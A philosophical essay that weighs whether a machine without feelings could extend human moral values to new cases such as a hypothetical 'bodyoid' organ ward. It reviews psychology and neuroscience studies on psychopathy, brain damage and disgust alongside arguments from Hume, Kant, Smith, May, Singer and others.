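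The correlation between psychopathy and atypical judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests, though the correlation for the reasoning tests could be due to chance. These numbers may be too high, since the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, but that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The results also varied widely. Guy Kahane and his colleagues had given sacrificial dilemmas and the same psychopathy questionnaire to four groups, and found correlations of 0.29, 0.22, −0.05 and −0.33.

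Most participants were students or members of the public who filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Fewer than one in ten came from an offender or psychiatric sample, so the meta-analysis mostly compares ordinary people who differ somewhat in callousness. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between the kinds of sample, but with so few offenders they could easily have missed one.

Marshall and colleagues separately analyzed six studies in which people rated how relevant various concerns are to their moral judgments, and these results are more favorable to sentimentalism. More psychopathic participants gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26, and somewhat less to fairness, purity and authority. The researchers don't call this a deficit, because people can reasonably differ in what they give weight to. But it fits the earlier toy model, in which two reasoners who weigh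 things differently still agree on most cases.

Psychopathy may also affect what people would do more than what they think is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas. For each one, they asked whether it is acceptable to do the harmful act for the greater good and whether the student would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially those related to a lack of feeling, were more likely to say that they would do it, but not more likely to call it acceptable. A sentimentalist who thinks that judging an act wrong requires some aversion to it could reply that these students only reported a standard, rather than judging the act wrong. But if so, people's verdicts can't count as evidence for or against the theory, and the objection to machines is about verdicts.

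The philosopher Heidi Maibom doubts that a lack of feeling explains why psychopathic people judge differently, even where they do. In 2005 she argued that their moral failings come from a deficit in practical reasoning, and Joshua May has since taken up the argument. People who attend narrowly to what they want, and keep pursuing it when circumstances change, will find it hard to see what a moral principle requires of them. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, describes someone rather different, who scores at or above average on intelligence tests, has no trouble working out how to get what they want, and often manipulates others skillfully. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can plan a fraud well and still be bad at revising a plan.

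If Maibom is right, we can learn little from psychopathy about what feeling contributes, because faulty reasoning could produce the same differences. In a later paper, Maibom warns against drawing quick conclusions about empathy and moral judgment from the disorder. Psychopathic people seem to have some empathy, but less than other people, and they differ among themselves. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that offenders' total psychopathy scores had no meaningful relation to their choices in moral dilemmas, but separate facets of psychopathy predicted different choices, so a total score can hide effects that cancel out.

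### Brain damage

An injury in adulthood can reduce a person's emotions while leaving intelligence mostly intact, so it allows a cleaner test. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain needed for normal emotional responses. They compared them with twelve people who had damage in other parts of the brain and twelve healthy people.

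When the six patients looked at pictures of disasters and mutilations, their skin conductance responses (the slight changes in sweating that go with emotional arousal) were abnormally weak. A psychologist who did not know what the study was testing rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The sixth was moderately impaired in empathy and embarrassment and mildly impaired in guilt. The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143. People with this kind of damage can usually still state their society's moral rules.

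Each participant read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to the action proposed in each. Koenigs and colleagues called a scenario "personal" if the action would directly harm someone in a way that most people find very upsetting. They called a personal scenario "low-conflict" if the comparison groups agreed on it completely or almost completely.

| Type of scenario | Number | Example of the action | How the six patients answered |
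|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | – | Like the other groups |
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Like the other groups |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All said no every time |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | Yes much more often than the other groups |

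In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. In each of the thirteen scenarios, a larger share of the patients said yes than of either comparison group. With only six patients, these ratios are imprecise, and the difference from the healthy group was at the edge of statistical significance. But this consistency makes it unlikely that one or two odd scenarios caused the result.

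Ten healthy people rated the high-conflict and low-conflict personal scenarios about equally emotional, so greater upset does not explain why a lack of feeling mattered more in the high-conflict ones. The two kinds differed in whether ordinary rules settled the case. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who feel no aversion to harming someone rely on rules they can state, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. The patients answer like everyone else when only one rule applies or both agree. When the rules conflict, feeling would normally hold people back from the harmful act, but the patients choose to save the greater number.

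This is the best evidence for the objection's first step, and it also suggests how the second could be true. Shaun Nichols's idea that people can apply stored rules without feeling anything would explain why the patients answered normally in most scenarios. They seem to need feeling when stored rules don't settle the question. A machine that had learned every human rule but had nothing that functioned like aversion might show the same pattern, answering normally until the rules conflict.

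Later studies have mostly repeated the finding. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on patients with brain lesions, reports that people with ventromedial damage more often choose to sacrifice one person in extreme personal dilemmas, decide faster than others and have weaker skin responses. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people endorse harm for the greater good less often when their skin responses to a dilemma are stronger. People with frontotemporal dementia, which often makes them emotionally shallow, also tend to favor the sacrifice, as do some people with traumatic injuries to the frontal lobes.

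Ventromedial damage does more than remove feeling, though. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, giving up money because the offer makes them angry. Koenigs and colleagues explain that the damage dulls concern for others but also makes it harder to control one's temper. *The role of social cognition in decision making* is more skeptical, concluding that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both results. It also points out that the players in the game won or lost real money, while the people who read about runaway trolleys made no actual decisions.

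The patients may also have a problem with imagination. The review of lesion research reports that they judge accidental harm and failed attempts to harm mainly by the outcome, with too little attention to intentions. It suggests that they have trouble responding to anything that is not in front of them, including the future effects of their own actions. If so, they might sacrifice the one person because they don't fully picture doing it.

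Another group of patients gives some reason to doubt this explanation. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people with damage on both sides of the brain to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagining scenes. These patients approved of sacrificing one person significantly less often than the comparison group did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. If poor imagination were enough to make people choose to save the greater number, these patients should have done so too. In both groups of patients, the verdicts changed with the emotional response, as a sentimentalist would expect.

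Another difficulty is that Koenigs and colleagues asked participants whether they *would* do the act, and Tassy's students answered that question differently from the question of whether the act was acceptable. A person might think it wrong to smother a baby to save a group but admit that he would do it, or think it right but be unable to do it. The six patients may therefore have shared other people's view of what is right and differed only in what they could bring themselves to do. The results still show that emotion affects decisions in hard cases, but they are weaker evidence that it affects moral verdicts.

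### Alexithymia, autism and pain

Alexithymia is a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. It varies in degree and occurs in many people with no brain injury. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links the trait to a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several, and attributes this to weaker concern for the person who would die. People with alexithymia may still have emotions they cannot name, so the trait is a poor stand-in for having no feelings. The finding does suggest that the important feeling in these dilemmas is specifically concern for the victim.

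If moral judgment requires such concern, a group of people who lacked it and still took morality seriously would be a counterexample. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people are such a group. On the account of autism she relied on, they have as little empathy as psychopaths. Yet many autistic people care a great deal about acting rightly, and they often work out what to do by looking for rules and applying them consistently. Experiments also indicated that autistic children can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Since Kennett took both psychopaths and autistic people to lack empathy, she reasoned that it couldn't be what separated them. She concluded, as Kant had, that the concern to act on reasons makes someone a moral agent.

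Her argument fails if autistic people do not lack empathy in the sense that matters. Psychologists now commonly distinguish working out what another person thinks or feels from sharing or caring about it. Autistic people often find the first difficult, at least with non-autistic people, but many respond strongly to distress once they are aware of it. In 2010 the psychologist Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues measured brain activity in people who knew that someone close to them was in pain. A weaker response was associated with alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, and not with autism. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, so researchers who didn't measure it in earlier studies could have mistaken its effects for those of autism.

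Without that premise, autistic people are no longer an example of moral judgment without felt concern. An autistic person who applies a rule against cruelty with unusual consistency may do so because cruelty upsets her. But the later evidence does not show that feeling is necessary. Kennett could still be right that a desire to find and follow good reasons can guide people, autistic or not, when social intuition fails. That desire would then be one source of moral motivation among several.

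Research on people born unable to feel physical pain gets closer to what a machine might lack. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied people with this rare condition, called congenital insensitivity to pain, and published their first results in 2006. The patients could recognize pain in faces, and when they read descriptions of painful events, they estimated the pain about as other people did. But when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than other people did, and felt less aversion.

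In a brain-imaging study three years later, Danziger and colleagues found that two regions usually active when people see others in pain responded normally in these patients. So a person can respond to pain in others without ever having felt it. The 2006 study also found that more empathic patients gave higher ratings, which was not true of the comparison group. The patients seemed to make up for the missing experience by caring about the other person and imagining what the injury must be like.

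These studies concern how much something hurts rather than whether causing it is wrong, so they bear on the first step only indirectly. But they illustrate one way a missing feeling could go unnoticed. The patients judged like others when they had a description or a face to go by, because other people had already supplied the reaction. They went wrong when they saw only the event and had to supply the reaction themselves. In the toy model's terms, their predicted aversion was too low in these cases. A machine asked about a practice that nobody has yet experienced would be in a similar position.

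### Adding disgust

Experimenters have also tried to change people's verdicts by adding an emotion that has nothing to do with the act. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized volunteers to feel disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. The volunteers then judged acts more harshly when the descriptions contained that word. A few even condemned a student who had only tried to choose interesting topics for discussion. Three years later Simone Schnall and colleagues tested the effects of foul smells, a dirty desk and a disgusting film clip. Other researchers used bitter drinks. If disgust from a smell could make an act seem wrong, feeling would appear to cause moral judgments directly, whatever reasons people gave for them.

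Incidental disgust has at most a small effect on moral judgment. Fu cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin among the objections to the view that emotions are essential to moral judgment. Landy and Goodwin combined published and unpublished experiments and found that incidental disgust made verdicts harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Smells and tastes had the largest effect. When they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect disappeared.

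In one of the better-known taste experiments, 57 students drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and then judged six moral transgressions. Those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly. In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported repeating the experiment in eleven samples with a total of 1,137 participants. They found a much smaller average effect than the original study had, and could not distinguish it from zero. This does not rule out every effect of incidental disgust, but it removes much of the reason to think that a passing feeling can create a moral verdict.

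May takes the weak effects as evidence against giving emotion a leading role. Kauppinen (2019), in *What is sentimentalism?*, agrees that people have exaggerated the causal influence of feeling, but thinks that many of the sentimentalist philosophers' main arguments survive. The sentimentalist claim was always about what people feel towards the act, such as anger at a thief because of the theft, rather than irritability caused by a smelly room. David Hume thought that people correct their moral sentiments for their passing moods, so he would have expected them to discount the smell. His theory predicts a null result if volunteers manage to do this.

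The reply is reasonable, but if experiments on unrelated disgust can't count against sentimentalism, the early positive results can't count in its favor either, though Haidt and others relied on them. Sentimentalists would instead need experiments that change how people feel about the act itself. To change how revolting people find a theft, an experimenter usually has to change the theft, for example by making the victim poorer, and this also changes the reasons for condemning it. A difference in verdicts could then come from the feeling or from the reasons. Research on brain damage avoids this problem because everyone reads the same story and only the reader's capacity to feel differs. The results from six patients in Iowa therefore matter more to the first step than all the experiments with bad smells.

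### From these people to machines

All of these people had feelings, and lived among others who did, while they learned morality. Koenigs's patients were injured as adults, after years of feeling shame, remorse and anger and seeing other people react in the same ways. Their knowledge of moral rules may have depended on those years, even if they no longer needed feeling to apply the rules. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to the same part of the brain before age sixteen can do more harm, leading to severe antisocial behavior and repeated failure to correct it. This suggests that feeling matters more for developing moral competence than for using it later.

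It is hard to tell what this implies for a machine. A system that never had feelings might resemble someone injured in early childhood, and its judgment could then be much less reliable than that of the adult patients. But people injured as children had to learn from their own encounters with others, using a damaged brain, whereas a machine can learn from an enormous record of what people with intact emotions have condemned, excused and regretted. Danziger's patients learned a good deal about pain in roughly that way, from others who could feel it, and they did well except when they had to judge an injury without seeing anyone's reaction.

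The other obstacle is that the tasks use familiar materials. Turiel built his from events that small children would recognize, such as hitting, stealing and chewing gum in class. The trolley dilemmas are strange, but everyone already knows that death is bad and that killing is normally wrong, so the participant only has to decide which consideration matters more. With human bodyoids, people first have to decide whether a body without a mind can be wronged at all. Someone who felt no disgust or awe at such a body might misjudge that question and still respond normally on Turiel's task and the low-conflict dilemmas. The high-conflict dilemmas are closer to a new case because the known rules do not settle them, and those were the ones on which the patients gave different answers.

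## Whether reasoning alone could carry human values to new cases

The patients with ventromedial damage chose differently from other people mainly when the rules they had learned came into conflict. A rationalist can accept this and still expect a machine to reach the right verdicts without feeling, because it doesn't have to reach them the way people do. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly without working much as a child does with pencil and paper. If good reasoning leads to the verdicts that people would give, a machine that reasons well will reach them too. Step 4 of the objection, that nothing else the machine has would yield the same verdicts, would then be false.

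Rationalists explain this power of reasoning in different ways. Immanuel Kant based it on what any rational being can will, and the contemporary philosopher Michael Smith bases it on the desires that ideal reasoners would share. Joshua May points to the quick inferences behind ordinary moral judgment, and Peter Singer to the demand for consistency. All of them have to answer two arguments from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

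### What Hume thought reason lacks

Hume's first argument is that moral opinions can't come from reason alone, because they influence what people do and reason alone can't. Reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or works out causes and effects, and neither moves a person who doesn't already care about the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* quotes an earlier version from Francis Hutcheson. He argued that knowing that a hundred happinesses are more than one won't lead anyone without benevolence to seek the happiness of the hundred, just as knowing that a hundred stones are more than one won't lead someone with no desire for heaps to pile them up.

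Hume's argument has a gap even when applied to people. It needs the principle that something that cannot motivate by itself cannot produce anything that does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* points out that he never defends this principle. Reasoning might produce a moral judgment, which might then move the person in some other way.

If people ask a machine only for a verdict, the argument matters even less. Suppose the hospital ethics committee asks a system whether the hospital may keep bodyoids, and the members intend to act on the answer. The members supply the motivation, much as a patient does when following a doctor's advice. A sentimentalist may refuse to call the answer a moral judgment if the system has no inclination to act on it, but the committee can still use it. The argument becomes important again if the system runs the ward itself, because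 the system then needs something that makes it do what it has concluded is right.

Hume's second argument, about content, is harder to avoid. He held that the understanding can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact, and that it cannot find vice by doing either. If the wickedness of killing a parent consisted in a relation, a sapling that outgrew and killed the oak it came from would be wicked too. If it were a fact about the act, someone who examined a murder closely would find it, but they find only the killer's passions, motives, intentions and thoughts. Likewise, even if a system had a complete description of the bodyoid ward, "wrong" and "permissible" would not be among the facts in it.

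Kantians reply that Hume left out a third use of reason, working out what to will, but they then have to show that it leads to definite conclusions. Hume's own position also allows a machine to infer moral conclusions, which defenders of the objection tend to overlook. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people first need feeling to acquire the ideas of virtue and vice, but can afterwards infer particular moral conclusions from facts about how observers respond to a character trait. Hume often makes such inferences himself. A machine could likewise conclude that keeping bodyoids is wrong because informed and impartial people would disapprove of it. That would refute step 4, but not by reason alone, since the crucial premise is about human feelings, which the machine has to predict in a new case.

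### Kant's law for rational beings

Kant held that the moral law binds rational beings because they are rational, whatever they feel. If a machine were a rational agent, the law would therefore bind it as it binds people. To test an action, the agent states a maxim, which gives the act and its purpose, and asks whether everyone could adopt it. Some maxims would defeat themselves if everyone adopted them. For example, if everyone made false promises to get loans, nobody would believe the promises. Other maxims could become universal, but an agent could not will this without contradicting itself. Kant's example is never helping anyone, which conflicts with willing the help that every person will sometimes need.

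A machine could apply the first of these tests, but the test gives some odd results. Simon Blackburn considers the maxim of paying one's credit card bill every month to avoid interest and late fees. If card companies made money only from interest and fees, they would go bankrupt if everyone followed this maxim, and nobody could pay a card bill. Yet there is nothing wrong with paying on time. Jesse Prinz points out that everyone could kick children on sight without making the practice incoherent.

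A Kantian can apply the second test to Prinz's example. The kicker was once a child himself, and can't will that adults kick children whenever they like. The argument seems right, but only because humans are vulnerable and mind being hurt. A machine that never needed help and felt no pain could will universal indifference without conflict. It would have to run the test on behalf of humans, with their needs as inputs. It could do this, since it can learn what people need, but its conclusions would then depend on what humans are like and not only on what it is to be rational.

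The maxim "I will keep a mindless human body in order to supply organs" passes the first test easily, because if every hospital adopted it, there would be more organs. Kant also said that people must never treat humanity merely as a means, but by humanity he meant rational nature, and a bodyoid has none. A machine that followed Kant strictly would probably approve of the ward. Someone who thinks a living human body deserves respect for its own sake will reply that the maxim left out the most important thing about the case, and the machine can't use the tests to find out whether that is true.

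Kantians usually say that practical judgment decides which facts belong in a maxim. The University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes a recent proposal by the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu to give this task to language models. She accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but thinks they can behave as a Kantian agent would. She argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are sensitive enough to context to decide which facts matter. She compares them to children who learn honesty by imitating adults before they understand morality. Her proposal may work well in familiar cases. But a transformer learns what is relevant from what people have written, so the human judgments that Kant's tests need would enter before the reasoning starts, and there are few such judgments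 about bodyoids for it to imitate.

### Smith's ideal reasoners

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people can use reason to criticize desires as well as beliefs. Desires can be faulty because they are inconsistent with one another, too tied to particular cases, or different from what people would want if they vividly imagined the outcome. He expected that all possible reasoners, human or not, would end up with the same basic desires if they corrected all such faults. A machine that reasoned perfectly would then want what people would want if they reasoned perfectly, so it could extend human values by working out its own.

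Smith no longer accepts this argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them for reasons that satisfy him, and brings his own views into reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon ends up believing in duties based on what people can justify to one another. To say that one of them started from bad premises, Smith would have to know which premises deserve belief. He can't pick the ones that ideal reasoners would agree on, because that agreement is what the argument is meant to prove. Sharon Street has pressed a related objection to convergence.

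Smith faced the same difficulty with Gilbert Harman's "successful criminal", who sees no reason to spare his victims. Smith had replied that such people are intellectually arrogant. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate, and Smith now admits that he couldn't say what arrogance is without assuming which desires ideal reasoners share.

One of Smith's own corrections also wouldn't apply to a machine without feelings. Following Bernard Williams, he thinks people are incoherent if imagining an outcome pleases them but they have no tendency to bring it about. A machine that feels no pleasure can't be incoherent in this way. When the committee member pictures the ward, her distress may give her a new desire that reason requires her to take into account. The machine could picture the same ward in as much detail and remain coherent without any such desire.

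Smith's new argument starts by defining an agent as something that has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Agents can be better or worse at this. The best would do what they have reason to do in almost any circumstances, but other agents might interfere with them, and they might undermine their own future abilities. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would want all agents to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would not want to interfere with them. Every ideal agent would have these desires, including an artificial one, whether or not it felt compassion.

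If the argument succeeds, a machine has a reason, independent of pity, to care about the patients who need organs. But a follower of Hume can ask why an agent powerful enough to dominate everyone else is defective as an agent. Smith answers by counting living among other ideal agents as part of being ideal, but he postpones arguing that this is the best conception of an agent. Even if he is right, the two desires support helping the patients but don't explain the recoil from the bodyoid, because it is not an agent and has no abilities that anyone could protect.

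Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, raises a problem that applies directly to the recoil. People treat some preferences as mere tastes and others as ideals. Allan Gibbard treats his dislike of spinach as a taste, since he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. Sobel argues that Smith's reasoners would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, as well as on the ideals themselves.

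Disgust at the bodyoid ward could be a taste, or it could express an ideal. If it is a taste, the objection disappears once people get used to the ward, but if it expresses an ideal, getting used to the ward is a kind of corruption. A machine could reason correctly from either assumption, and would reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait for people's disgust to fade.

Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that moral commitments don't require people to expect all rational agents to share them. A person can oppose cruelty wholeheartedly while accepting that a perfectly rational alien might not. But someone who accepts this has no reason to expect that a machine would come to oppose cruelty just by reasoning well.

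### May's fast inferences

May's rationalism is a theory about how people in fact judge, so it doesn't depend on what all possible reasoners would want. *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May 2019) compares moral judgment to watching the opening of a film. Viewers who see two people looking sad and angry in separate rooms of the same home infer, without noticing, that they are a couple who have just quarreled. May thinks people judge conduct in the same way, by quickly working out how much harm someone did, whether they intended it, and whether they acted or failed to act. People also judge harm slightly more harshly when it is a means to the agent's goal than when it is a side effect. A meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and May, which covered more than 100 studies and 24,000 participants, supports this finding.

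In this account, emotion helps people to reason. Someone watches a video about Syrian refugees, feels compassion, and notices suffering that she had not fully recognized. She then infers that her country should take the refugees in. May says that surprise at an unexpected mathematical claim can direct attention in the same way. If compassion only directs attention, a machine that detected the suffering by other means would not need compassion. This version of rationalism is the most useful to someone who wants to build such a machine, because experimenters have already identified many of the features the machine would have to track.

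Kauppinen replies that the experiments show people making inferences about non-moral facts, such as what someone intended, which Hume also thought people did. The dispute is over how people get from those facts to a verdict, and the experiments don't show that they do it by inference. Kauppinen gives the example of someone who reasons that Clinton lied, that lying is wrong, and that Clinton therefore did something wrong. The reasoning is fine, but it needs the premise that lying is wrong, and people can't infer every premise from another. May discusses how people reason from moral principles but says little about how they reason their way to them. One sentimentalist answer to how people reach the principle about lying is that they resent particular lies and generalize from those feelings.

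Kauppinen also makes a point that helps the other side in the debate about machines: if people pick up their moral tendencies from one another, emotion can explain even the judgments of someone who never responds emotionally. Human emotion could explain a machine's judgments in the same way, but only where people have already formed the premise the machine needs. The features on May's list all concern what an agent does to a victim. The surgeon at the bodyoid ward acts intentionally and uses the body as a means, but the machine can't determine from these facts whether there is a victim.

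### Julie and Mark

If people reason their way to moral verdicts, they should usually have reasons, even if they need time to find them. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy ran an experiment that seemed to show otherwise. They told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex. In the version that Everyday Psych reprints, Julie is taking birth control pills and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. Most participants said it was wrong but struggled to explain why, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

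The course slides *moral dumbfounding what it is* report how often participants admitted that they could not find the words to explain themselves. In the incest story, 23 participants made 38 such statements. In a story about cannibalism, 11 participants made 24, and only two participants made one when discussing whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. But the final sample was just 30 people, and the researchers never published the study in a peer-reviewed journal.

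Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, tested Jacobson and Railton's reply that participants had real reasons for their verdict. Their participants tended not to believe that the siblings had done no harm. The experimenters could make people look dumbfounded even when those people had reasons that survived every counterargument, and they later took back what they had said. According to the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, only 14 participants had no supporting reason. Three of them disapproved of the incest, and only one was stubborn and puzzled in the way Haidt had described. Other experimenters have since produced dumbfounded participants, so the state probably exists, but it is poor evidence that people usually condemn things for no reason.

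This supports the view that a machine could extend human values by reasoning. A verdict that looked like pure disgust turns out to rest largely on a belief about harm, and a machine that knew enough about families could form the same belief, provided it doubted the story as the participants did. However, the results don't show that the participants would have condemned the siblings if they hadn't cared what happened to them.

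People may also struggle to explain a verdict because their reason for it concerns a whole society. Cognition and Culture's *Astuti and Bloch on “Incest, intentionality, and morality”* describes a study in Madagascar by Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch, who argue that people thinking about incest consider two separate questions: who is to blame, and what society would be like if incest were permitted. The second question involves a threat to the whole system of kinship and is much harder to talk about. It resembles Kant's question of what would happen if everyone adopted a maxim. Someone who recoils from bodyoids may likewise have a dim idea of what a society that farmed human bodies would become. A machine could try to spell that idea out, and might do it better than she can.

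Reflection can also lead people away from common verdicts. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) compared American adults' scores on a test of cognitive reflection with the acts they considered wrong whatever society thought. The test measures how readily people question their first answer. More reflective people were more selective about what they moralized, which fits the idea that they would single out harmful acts such as fraud. This is a problem for a rationalist who denies step 4. If reflection makes people give up verdicts that others keep, a machine that relied entirely on reflection might give them up too, and extend human values in ways most people would not. The rationalist can say that the machine would be right, but that is a reply to step 6.

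### From human pain to animal pain

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. Someone who wants others in his group to accept what he does has to give an impartial reason, one that would hold for anyone in his place, and not just say that it benefits him. He then can't consistently ignore that reason when it favors strangers. Singer thinks concern for others may have started with feelings for relatives, and that this need for consistency spreads it from the family to the tribe, then to humanity, and then to animals.

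The last of these extensions can be set out as an argument:

1. It is wrong to cause a person severe pain for a small benefit.
2. What makes this wrong is how bad the pain is for the one who suffers it, whatever the sufferer's species.
3. A pig can suffer severe pain.
4. So it is wrong to cause a pig severe pain for a small benefit.

Reasoning contributes a good deal to this argument. Biologists can find evidence for the third premise, and logic leads from the premises to the conclusion. Reasoning can also discredit rivals to the second premise. If someone says that pain matters only in beings that can talk, Singer can ask about newborn babies. But reason did not supply the second premise, which extends concern from people to pigs. A person who insists that human pain matters because it is human may be callous, but has not contradicted himself or got a fact wrong. Reason didn't supply the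 first premise either, but almost everyone already accepts it.

Consistency doesn't settle which way to extend a value, either. May considers people who object to harming pets but not to factory farming, and suggests that researchers might find they do so mainly because pets are cute. To be consistent, these people would then have to either stop accepting factory farming or stop objecting when someone beats a dog. Hardly anyone would consider the second option, and a sentimentalist would say this is because people can't watch someone beat a dog without distress. A machine guided by consistency alone would have no reason to prefer rejecting factory farming.

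Singer could answer that a dog's pain is a reason from any impartial point of view. But in his account, people start giving impartial reasons because others in the group demand them, which dogs can't do. Someone has to include dogs among those whose pain counts before a dog's pain can count as a reason.

The second premise is that severe pain can make an act wrong, which leaves open whether other things can too. A machine that took it to mean that only severe pain can make an act wrong would conclude that no one can wrong a body that feels no pain, and would approve of the bodyoid ward at once. Logic is enough to avoid this mistake, but people can't work out whether a human body has some other claim on them just by being consistent with what they think about pain.

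### What changed people's minds about slavery

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks reflection can take people far beyond their instincts, and he cites slavery as historical evidence. He points out that people lived alongside slaves for thousands of years and saw them suffer every day, yet almost never objected until the eighteenth century, even though they had instinctive compassion all that time. In his view, this changed because people generalized from those instincts through explicit reasoning, which became part of a written culture. Some people have since been exposed so much to ideas such as concern for distant strangers that they now feel them deeply.

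Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's innate drives might bear on AI safety, replied that this concern is less unnatural than Millidge suggests. He argues that every moral movement draws on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, justice or indignation, which is why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Byrnes adds that hostility to foreigners also draws on innate motives, and he accepts that the values people end up with may not be fully determined.

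Both could be right. Byrnes's example suggests that a moral idea won't attract followers unless it appeals to some innate motive. It doesn't explain why people turned against slavery when they did, since compassion is far older than abolition. But the ability to reason is just as old, and many ancient philosophers reasoned well and still accepted slavery. Millidge also understates how much people objected. Slaves rebelled many times in the ancient world, and the bishop Gregory of Nyssa denounced slave-owning in the fourth century. The silence that needs explaining is mostly that of slave owners and people who lived comfortably among them, and both groups had an interest in keeping quiet.

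Knowing whether reasoning or feeling came first when individuals changed their minds would help to decide between the two views. If Millidge is right, many people accepted an argument first and came to feel its force later. May cites research showing that people who become vegetarians for moral reasons are more likely to develop disgust at meat. That fits this order, but their moral reasons may have begun with compassion for animals. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson is just as hard to classify. He took up the subject in 1785 to win a Latin essay prize at Cambridge, and what he read about the slave trade distressed him so much that he devoted his life to ending it. Although he began with an academic exercise, descriptions of suffering seem to have moved him more than any argument. To establish the order, historians would need the letters and diaries of many ordinary converts, because the famous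 ones wrote about their conversions afterwards.

Historians could also compare British towns, many of which petitioned against the slave trade. Some may have received mainly printed arguments, while others heard former slaves speak or saw pictures of people packed into a ship's hold. If towns petitioned about as often after receiving the arguments alone as after receiving the testimony and pictures, that would favor Millidge's view. If the arguments had little effect until people had seen or heard about the suffering, that would favor Byrnes's.

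Neither comparison would show that reasoning can produce agreement among people whose moral views start far apart, which is closer to what a machine without feelings would need. Smith once claimed that the history of moral argument gives grounds to expect such agreement. Sobel argued that the evidence would have to show good reasoning leading people from radically different cultures to agree. Much past agreement fails this test because the arguments were faulty, the audience was in no position to object, or both sides already shared a moral education or a religion. Abolition is a doubtful example because British abolitionists and their opponents mostly shared a religion, and ending slavery in the United States took a civil war, which could succeed without changing the slaveholders' minds.

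Byrnes's view needs a sharper test as well. His list of innate motives is so broad that almost any movement will match one of them. He could attribute a rise in concern for insects to compassion, and a rise in contempt for them to another motive on the list. He would have to name in advance a moral change that innate motives could not support, so that historians could look for it.

Even if Millidge were clearly right, that would not show that reason alone can extend human values, because in his account people used reasoning to generalize social instincts they already had. A machine that reasoned just as well would also need starting points, and the most obvious source is what people with those instincts have written.

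## What a model learns about emotion from human text

A language model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. People's feelings affect what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well must learn a good deal about emotion, whether or not it has any. A model could therefore lack felt responses, as step 3 of the objection claims, and still reach human verdicts, contrary to step 4, if what it learned from text guides its judgments in new cases the way a feeling would guide a person's.

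### Why predicting text rewards representing emotion

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples of why emotion matters for this task. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Suppose the text is a letter to a newspaper about bodyoids, in which the writer begins with the shortage of kidneys and then describes a visit to the ward. Tracking her reaction helps the model predict whether she will ask for more wards or for a ban, and she may show that reaction long before she names a feeling.

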